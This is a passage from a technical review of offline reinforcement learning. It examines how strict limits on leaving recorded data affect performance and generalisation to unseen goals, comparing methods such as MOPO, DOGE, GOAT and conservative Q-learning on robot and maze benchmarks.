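Another test made NEUBAY's stopping rule stricter. The rule ends a rollout when uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which is the ζ quantile of the uncertainty on recorded moves. The standard setting, ζ = 1, uses the maximum. At ζ = 0.9, one recorded move in ten is uncertain enough to end a rollout, so a rollout of typical recorded moves lasts about ten steps. The average score on D4RL locomotion falls from 80.1 at ζ = 1 to 69.6 at 0.999, 45.1 at 0.99 and 22.5 at 0.9.

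This fall comes mainly from overestimated values rather than missed goals. A short rollout depends heavily on the value estimate for its last state, and NEUBAY has no penalty to keep that estimate down. In the runs that failed, the estimated values were far above the returns the policies earned. Sims and colleagues found the same fault at edge-of-reach states. MOReL can stop rollouts earlier without this problem because it gives the last state a low value.

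Stopping rollouts at an uncertainty threshold seems to work better than stopping them at a fixed length. With a fixed limit of 256 steps for every rollout, the D4RL locomotion average was 70.6, and the Walker2d medium score fell from 106.4 to 60.2. The paper uses no threshold above the largest recorded uncertainty, so its results do not show how NEUBAY would perform without an uncertainty limit.

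The paper also tested NEUBAY without the policy's memory, to see whether its success comes from adapting during an episode, as in the bandit. On D4RL locomotion the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and on NeoRL it rose from 64.7 to 66.8, so long rollouts evidently matter more than adaptation in these tasks. On AntMaze, however, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 without memory, perhaps because the robot has to remember what it has learned about the maze.

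### Choosing settings with real returns

Most of the published scores depend on something close to running a hundred versions of a policy and keeping the best, which a designer cannot do in a truly offline task.

Rigter and colleagues tried three combinations of rollout length and pessimism for RAMBO on each dataset and reported the best result in the real environment. On 4 of the 12 locomotion datasets, the best combination had λ = 0, which switches off the model's pessimism. They then tested choosing the combination offline, using the size and stability of the value estimates during training. This lowered the total score from 826.2 to 785.5, a modest loss, though the three candidates themselves came from earlier experience with the method.

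NEUBAY's search on D4RL locomotion covered 15 combinations of a learning rate and the share of real data, again choosing the best by real returns. The final evaluation used 20 episodes for each of six training runs. Testing all 15 combinations that thoroughly would take 1,800 episodes, or up to 1.8 million real steps, more than the medium dataset contains.

If a designer could pick the best of the penalty test's five values of λ for each D4RL locomotion dataset, NEUBAY's average would rise from 80.1 to 86.8, above VIPO's 83.6. Some of that gain would come from picking lucky runs, but the possible gain from choosing the right strictness is larger than the gap between the leading methods. A designer working offline, however, has no real returns to guide the choice.

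Methods with fixed settings avoid part of this problem. SCAS uses the same settings on all D4RL and NeoRL datasets. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, also use fixed settings, with a method that lies between worst-case and average-case planning. It draws several models, keeps the k that predict the lowest value for a move, and gives the lowest of these the most weight:

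weight of model i ∝ exp(−qᵢ/λ)

Here qᵢ is the value that model i predicts. If two models remain, with values of 3 and 5, then λ = 1 gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The combined value is 3.24, compared with 3 for the worst case and 4 for the average. A larger k or λ makes the method less pessimistic. Lin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on D4RL, but someone had to choose the fixed settings, and a new task may need different ones.

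*NeoRL* recommends setting aside extra recordings to evaluate policies before anyone uses them, and describes this evaluation as a great challenge for existing methods. It is hardest for policies that leave the training data, because a second set of recordings from the same cautious source will probably not cover the states they reach either.

Even without tuning, scores from different papers are hard to compare. For plain imitation on Walker2d medium, Rigter and colleagues list a score of 6.6, Hepburn and colleagues list 39.4, and Mao and colleagues list 71.0. Different versions of the data or code may explain these differences, but they are larger than most gaps that supposedly separate strict methods from loose ones.

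### Goals that the recordings already reach

The benchmarks also contain few tasks in which a state restriction could lower performance most. In AntMaze, the recordings have average scores between 1.0 and 28.8, so some of them reach the goal, and an agent can solve these mazes by stitching recorded routes together. Medium-expert data already includes an expert's behaviour, so a strict method can score above 100 without learning any new behaviour.

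HalfCheetah medium comes closer to testing whether strict limits make an agent miss goals, because its recordings include no expert runs and faster gaits are possible. But running faster is a gradual improvement on the recorded behavior, and each small increase in speed earns a little more reward. An agent would have no such guidance toward a large reward in a room whose door is missing from the recordings.

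Newer benchmarks use more realistic data, but the ranking of strict and loose methods still depends heavily on which tasks and recordings a benchmark includes. NeoRL2 has tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with long delays, outside disturbances and limited coverage. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports that its method came first on four of the seven NeoRL2 datasets. TD3+BC was the strongest of the older methods there, ahead of RAMBO and other methods with learned models, but it is well behind RAMBO on D4RL locomotion.

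## Tests on goals and states outside the data

Unlike most benchmarks, some experiments deliberately omit something from the data, such as the target, part of the route or the starting position. In these experiments, a very strict limit on leaving the states the data covers can stop an agent from reaching goals that a milder limit allows. But removing the limit altogether usually makes performance worse, and some of the largest improvements came from giving the agent more knowledge without changing the limit.

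### One policy for many goals

In *goal-conditioned* learning, one policy learns to reach many goals. It receives the current state s and a goal state g, and chooses an action that should lead towards g. A delivery robot trained this way could go to any room on request. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal and 0 on arrival, so the best policy takes the fewest steps.

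A recording made for one goal can serve as an example for others. Suppose the robot set out from A for the charger in D but stopped in C. The recording doesn't show how to reach D, but it does show how to get from A to C. *Relabelling* replaces the original goal with a state that the robot reached later in the same recording, and recalculates the rewards to match.

Relabelling can't create a goal that the recordings lack, so room F never becomes a training goal. The robot may still reach F if goals are coordinates, because a network that has learned to move towards points on its right may also move correctly towards points on its left. This doesn't help if goals are room names, because the network has learned nothing about the name F.

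Restrictions on the policy carry over with little change. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) writes the usual objective as:

maximize: estimated return of π − α · (average of C(π(s, g), a) over the recorded moves)

The cost C measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded action a, and α sets how strictly that distance is limited. The limit restricts how the robot moves towards a goal but doesn't rule out any goal in advance.

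Tests measure different things depending on whether the recordings lack the goal itself (room F), part of the route (corridor E), or only a single trajectory from this start to this goal. In the last case, stitching recorded segments together is enough to reach the goal, so restricting the agent to covered states need not make it miss the goal.

### Robot arms with half the table missing

In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) built 26 simulated tasks in nine groups. In eight groups a robot arm reaches for a point or pushes, slides or lifts an object, and in the ninth a robot hand moves its fingers. They recorded a trained policy acting with added noise, then kept only the recordings that stayed within one region. In one pushing group, for example, the object stays on the right side of the table throughout.

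Nine tasks use familiar starts and goals, and the other 17 are unfamiliar. In four of the 17, only the object's starting position is new. In twelve, the goal lies in the region that Yang and colleagues filtered out, and four of those twelve also have a new starting position. The remaining task, for the robot hand, has more extreme goals than usual, but its recordings were unfiltered, so they may contain similar goals.

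Several of the methods use *weighted imitation*, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones:

maximize: the average of exp(β · A(s, a, g)) · log π(a | s, g)

The *advantage* A is how much better the recorded action is than what the policy would normally do. With β = 2, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with no advantage. The pessimistic methods were conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions, and MSG, which subtracts a multiple of the disagreement among five value networks from its value estimates. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

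| Method | Familiar tasks (9) | Unfamiliar tasks (17) |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, the paper's own method | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 89.3 | 60.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| MSG | 68.5 | 43.1 |
| Imitation with relabelling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| No restriction (DDPG) | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that weighted imitation generalises better than pessimistic methods, possibly because pessimism restricts the agent. The scores support the conclusion better than the explanation. Conservative Q-learning trails WGCSL by 19.4 points on familiar tasks and by 15.6 on unfamiliar ones. Much of its deficit is therefore unrelated to unseen goals.

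The comparison is fairer in the four reaching and lifting groups, where both methods average about 98 per cent on the familiar tasks. On the six unfamiliar tasks in those groups, WGCSL averages 86.6 per cent and conservative Q-learning 79.9. More than half of this gap comes from one task, lifting an object higher than in any recording, where WGCSL scores 66.6 and conservative Q-learning 44.6.

Weighted imitation also restricts the policy, because the policy learns only from recorded actions. The comparison is therefore between two ways of staying near the data, and the only unrestricted method did worse than both.

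### Turning the pessimism up and down

To isolate the effect of strictness, an experimenter has to change one setting of one algorithm. Yang and colleagues did this in a small task where the agent moves a point across a plane. The recordings lead mainly to goals on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie all the way around that circle and a second one of radius 20. For goals on the lower half of the inner circle or anywhere on the outer one, the recordings largely lack both the goal and part of the route to it.

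In the table, α is the weight of the pessimistic term in conservative Q-learning. At α = 0, the algorithm is the unrestricted method from the previous comparison. Success rates are in per cent.

| Recordings and test goals | α = 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 noisy, inner circle | 60 | 77 | 95 | 84 | 76 | 57 |
| 50 noisy, outer circle | 16 | 46 | 66 | 75 | 52 | 21 |
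| 10 expert, inner circle | 0 | 21 | 36 | 39 | 45 | 34 |
| 10 expert, outer circle | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

With 50 noisy recordings, too much pessimism makes the agent miss goals. Raising α from 1 to 5 lowers success on the outer circle from 75 to 21 per cent, although the data and the goals stay the same. But removing the pessimism lowers success further, to 16 per cent, because the agent overestimates the values of actions it has never tried.

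With ten expert recordings, no setting reaches more than 9 per cent of the goals on the outer circle, so loosening the limit doesn't help. Missing information can't fully explain this failure, because plain imitation reached 45 per cent of the same goals from the same recordings. The expert's rule is simply to move towards the goal, and a network that copies the expert can learn that rule and apply it elsewhere. Conservative Q-learning has to derive the rule from estimated values, which were apparently unreliable so far from the data.

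The robot tasks show a weaker version of the same pattern. When Yang and colleagues raised MSG's penalty weight from 5 to 7, success on familiar tasks rose from 68.5 to 69.9 per cent, while success on unfamiliar ones fell from 43.1 to 39.4 per cent. A designer who tunes strictness only on goals the data covers may therefore choose a setting too strict for goals outside the data.

### What the theory behind weighted imitation covers

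Yang and colleagues support their method with a bound on the loss relative to an expert that acts well for every goal:

loss ≤ 2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² · (imitation error + expert gap + d + sampling error)

R_max is the largest reward, and the expert gap is the difference between the behaviour the agent imitates and the true expert's behaviour. Weighted imitation is meant to reduce this gap by copying better actions. The term d is twice the largest difference, over all sets of start-goal pairs, between a set's probability in testing and its probability in training.

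If every test goal is missing from the data, d takes its largest value, 2. With the experiments' γ of 0.98 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is then at least 10,000, although no return can exceed 50. The bound is also the same for a goal just outside the data as for one far away. The theory therefore suggests which design choices might help but gives no useful guarantee for goals outside the data.

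According to a second theorem, the worst-case d is smallest when all start-goal pairs have equal weight in training, so rare pairs should count for more than they usually do. Reweighting can't give weight to a pair with no recordings. GOAT approximates equal weighting by using disagreement among five value networks as a sign of rarity, and gives the most uncertain pairs up to twice the weight of the most certain ones. Wanjari's distance penalty instead makes rare recorded moves less attractive.

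GOAT scored 67.9 per cent on the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 21.7 for plain imitation. Relabelling raised the score to 28.8, and weighting by advantage raised it to 53.1. Cutting the weight of weaker actions, usually to a twentieth, raised it to 62.1. The value ensemble and the extra weight for rare pairs added the rest.

The last step, which brought the result to 70.9 per cent, made the value estimates more pessimistic. In its stronger setting, training penalises overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates of the same size. Pessimism about values can therefore help an agent reach unseen goals, although adding conservative Q-learning's penalty to WGCSL did not help. Yang and colleagues chose some of GOAT's settings separately for each task group, so its lead may be smaller on a new task.

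### New rewards for old recordings

Yu and colleagues, who introduced MOPO's uncertainty penalty, changed the task rather than the target state. They gave recordings of HalfCheetah learning to run new rewards that included 15 points per unit of height at every step, so the robot had to jump. They also took recordings of a four-legged robot, the Ant, learning to run straight ahead, and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. Neither task has a single target state. In the recordings, the robots gain some height and move sideways a little, but they never do either new task well.

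| Average return | HalfCheetah jump | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded episode | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| MOPO without its penalty | −981 | 19 |
| MBPO, a similar method without a penalty | 2,971 | 14 |
| Best offline method without a learned model | 1,070 | 2,333 |

MOPO more than doubled the best recorded return for jumping. The methods without a learned model, which stay close to recorded actions, fell short of that recorded return. On the Ant task, one of these methods matched the best recorded return and MOPO beat it by only 9 per cent, so this task is weaker evidence that staying close to the data makes an agent miss a better result.

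The rows without a penalty are more informative because the data and the new task stay the same. On the Ant task, both unpenalised methods earned almost nothing. On the jumping task, their results differed, and their returns varied so much between runs that the size of the penalty's effect is unclear. A moderate penalty seems to have helped the agent go beyond its data. Without one, the agent probably followed false predictions, although Sims and colleagues' experiments suggest that uncorrected value estimates may have contributed too.

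Yu and colleagues then moved the Ant's target direction further from the recorded one. At 45 degrees, MOPO earned 2,571, below the best recorded return of 3,169. At 60 degrees it earned 841, about the same as the average recording, and at 90 degrees it earned −503, while the best recording earned 839. They conclude that MOPO can't generalise to a task for which even the best recordings are poor. They didn't vary the penalty at these angles, so it's unclear whether the model lacked the necessary information or the penalty made good directions look bad.

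In these two tasks, the imagined robot took random actions during rollouts because this worked better than using the current policy. Yu and colleagues suggest that random actions explored more unfamiliar states. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) develops this idea by using an optimistic policy to explore inside the model and training the final policy pessimistically on the result, so that the agent can practise widely but still act cautiously. The best average return in its comparison on the jumping task is 5,218.

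### A gap in the route through a maze

In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) kept the target but deleted all data from two small areas on the main paths to it. They used D4RL's recordings of a four-legged robot in medium and large mazes. Recordings remained close to both gaps, so the situation resembles corridor E between two covered rooms.

TD3+BC, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning all did much worse after the deletion. The paper's own method, DOGE, held up far better. DOGE allows unrecorded actions if they are close to the recorded ones, and it measures closeness with a network g(s, a) that estimates an action's average distance from the actions recorded in similar states. The policy must then satisfy:

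average of g(s, π(s)) ≤ G

The threshold G is the average value of g on the recorded actions. Suppose the data contain steering angles of 10 and 30 degrees in some state. Each angle is 0 degrees from itself and 20 from the other, an average of 10, so G is 10. An unrecorded angle of 20 degrees also has an average distance of 10 and passes, but 50 degrees has an average of 30 and fails. DOGE therefore lets the policy choose actions between recorded ones but discourages it from going far beyond them. When Li and colleagues made the threshold much stricter, it ruled out near-optimal policies.

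This limit applies to actions. To cross a gap between recorded states, DOGE relies on the value network to estimate sensible values there. In simple one-dimensional tasks, Li and colleagues found that value estimates were fairly accurate between recorded points and much worse beyond them. They also prove, under idealised assumptions about neural networks, that the estimated value of a new state-action pair stays close to that of the nearest recorded pair.

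The proof bounds how much the estimate can change, but not how wrong it can be if a wall separates two recorded places. The areas deleted from the data in the test were open paths, so it was always correct to treat the gaps as passable. The test therefore shows the possible benefit of a looser limit without measuring the possible harm.

### Unfamiliar states on the way to a familiar goal

An agent can fail outside its data even when nobody has removed any of that data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, studied this in eight environments with walking robots, robot arms and mazes. They found that existing methods often chose very good actions in states the data covered. Performance suffered mainly because the policy chose badly in unfamiliar states it entered during testing.

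They propose two remedies. The first is to collect data with wider coverage, even if the recorded behaviour is worse, for the same reason that exploration data helped Chen and colleagues' passive agents. The second is to keep adjusting the policy during testing, using the value function to improve its actions in the states it visits. This needs no new training data, but it works only if the value estimates are reliable in those states, and most restrictions are built on the assumption that they are not.

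In the same study, Park and colleagues compared weighted imitation with a method that directly maximizes estimated value while staying near recorded actions. The second method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On exploration data for HalfCheetah, for example, the second method scored 101 and weighted imitation scored 71 when both used the same value-learning method. These tests didn't withhold goals, but Yang and colleagues didn't include the second method in their comparison, so weighted imitation may not be the best choice for unseen goals either.

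Newer goal-conditioned benchmarks don't settle whether an agent can reach goals outside its data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) introduced *OGBench*, whose 85 datasets test stitching, long tasks and random outcomes, among other difficulties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a version that has five test goals per environment and labels every recorded move with a reward for one fixed goal. A high score on a stitching task doesn't show that an agent can reach uncovered goals, because it can complete the task using only states in the data.

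Other tests change the whole environment. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mediratta and colleagues tested agents on new levels and tasks. Popular offline methods did no better than plain imitation, according to the summary in *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026). Imitation also stays with recorded actions, so this result doesn't show that a less restrictive method would have done better.

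### When the pessimism has the wrong shape

Weltevrede and colleagues question whether the amount of pessimism is the right thing to measure. Their test uses a simulated arm with two joints, whose shoulder is fixed at a point on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. Training covers four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and testing covers positions all around the circle. The target never changes, so the training data lacks the other starting positions and the routes from them.

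To study pessimism alone, the researchers calculated the values instead of having an algorithm learn them, lowered them on purpose, and trained a network to reproduce the lowered values. In the *symmetric* version, they lowered the values in the same way at all four positions. In the *asymmetric* version, the reductions did not follow the rotation. The table gives the average return at new positions; a perfect agent earns about 1.

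| Largest reduction in value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Symmetric pessimism did no harm even when it was ten times as large as the best possible return. Moderate amounts helped, probably because they increased the difference in value between the best action and the others. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, an agent with symmetric values is very likely to act perfectly at new positions if this difference is large enough, however low the values are. They also prove that an agent with mild asymmetric pessimism can generalise far worse than one with extreme symmetric pessimism. Some of the drop to 0.23 has another cause, though, since that agent earned only 0.51 at the positions it trained on.

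This finding matters for offline learning because pessimistic methods usually lower their value estimates more where data is scarce. If most recordings come from the right side of a table, the values on the left will be lower, although pushing works the same way on both sides. A network trained on these values may learn a difference that doesn't exist. Weltevrede and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues (2025) with a related argument that pessimism can help an agent generalise when it can't observe which environment it is in.

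### Restriction or missing information

A second experiment with the arm helps separate the effect of the restriction from that of missing information. Weltevrede and colleagues first trained ordinary implicit Q-learning on recordings from a single shoulder position. At new positions, it earned returns of 0.49 with expert recordings and 0.32 with poor ones. Adding copies of the recordings rotated by quarter turns raised these returns to 0.94 and 0.61. Another version trained the policy to give the same output for an original input and a rotated one, without using rotated copies as extra examples, and earned 0.98 and 0.85.

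None of these changes loosened the algorithm's pessimism. The designers gave the agent knowledge it had lacked, that rotation makes no difference, and they could do so only because they knew about the symmetry in advance. If one side of the circle had contained a staircase, the same changes would have taught the agent something false.

Too much strictness clearly caused one large failure, the fall from 75 to 21 per cent on the outer circle in the point task. In the other cases it was at most part of the cause. With ten expert recordings, the agent could not reach the outer circle at any level of pessimism, and the Ant trained without a penalty received almost no reward. The maze with deleted areas provides the strongest evidence for a looser limit, but DOGE also differs from its competitors in ways other than strictness.

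None of these experiments varies the strictness of a rule about states while keeping the data, the learned model and a set of missing targets fixed. The test of MOPO's penalty comes closest, but it compares only two settings and changes the reward instead of removing a target. The point task has missing targets and six settings, but it limits the values of actions and has no learned model. Researchers could test this directly by deleting one region from a dataset, training a single model on the rest and running MOReL in that model with several thresholds. They would need to do this once with a reward in the deleted region and once with a hazard there, to measure both the reward the restriction misses and the harm it prevents.
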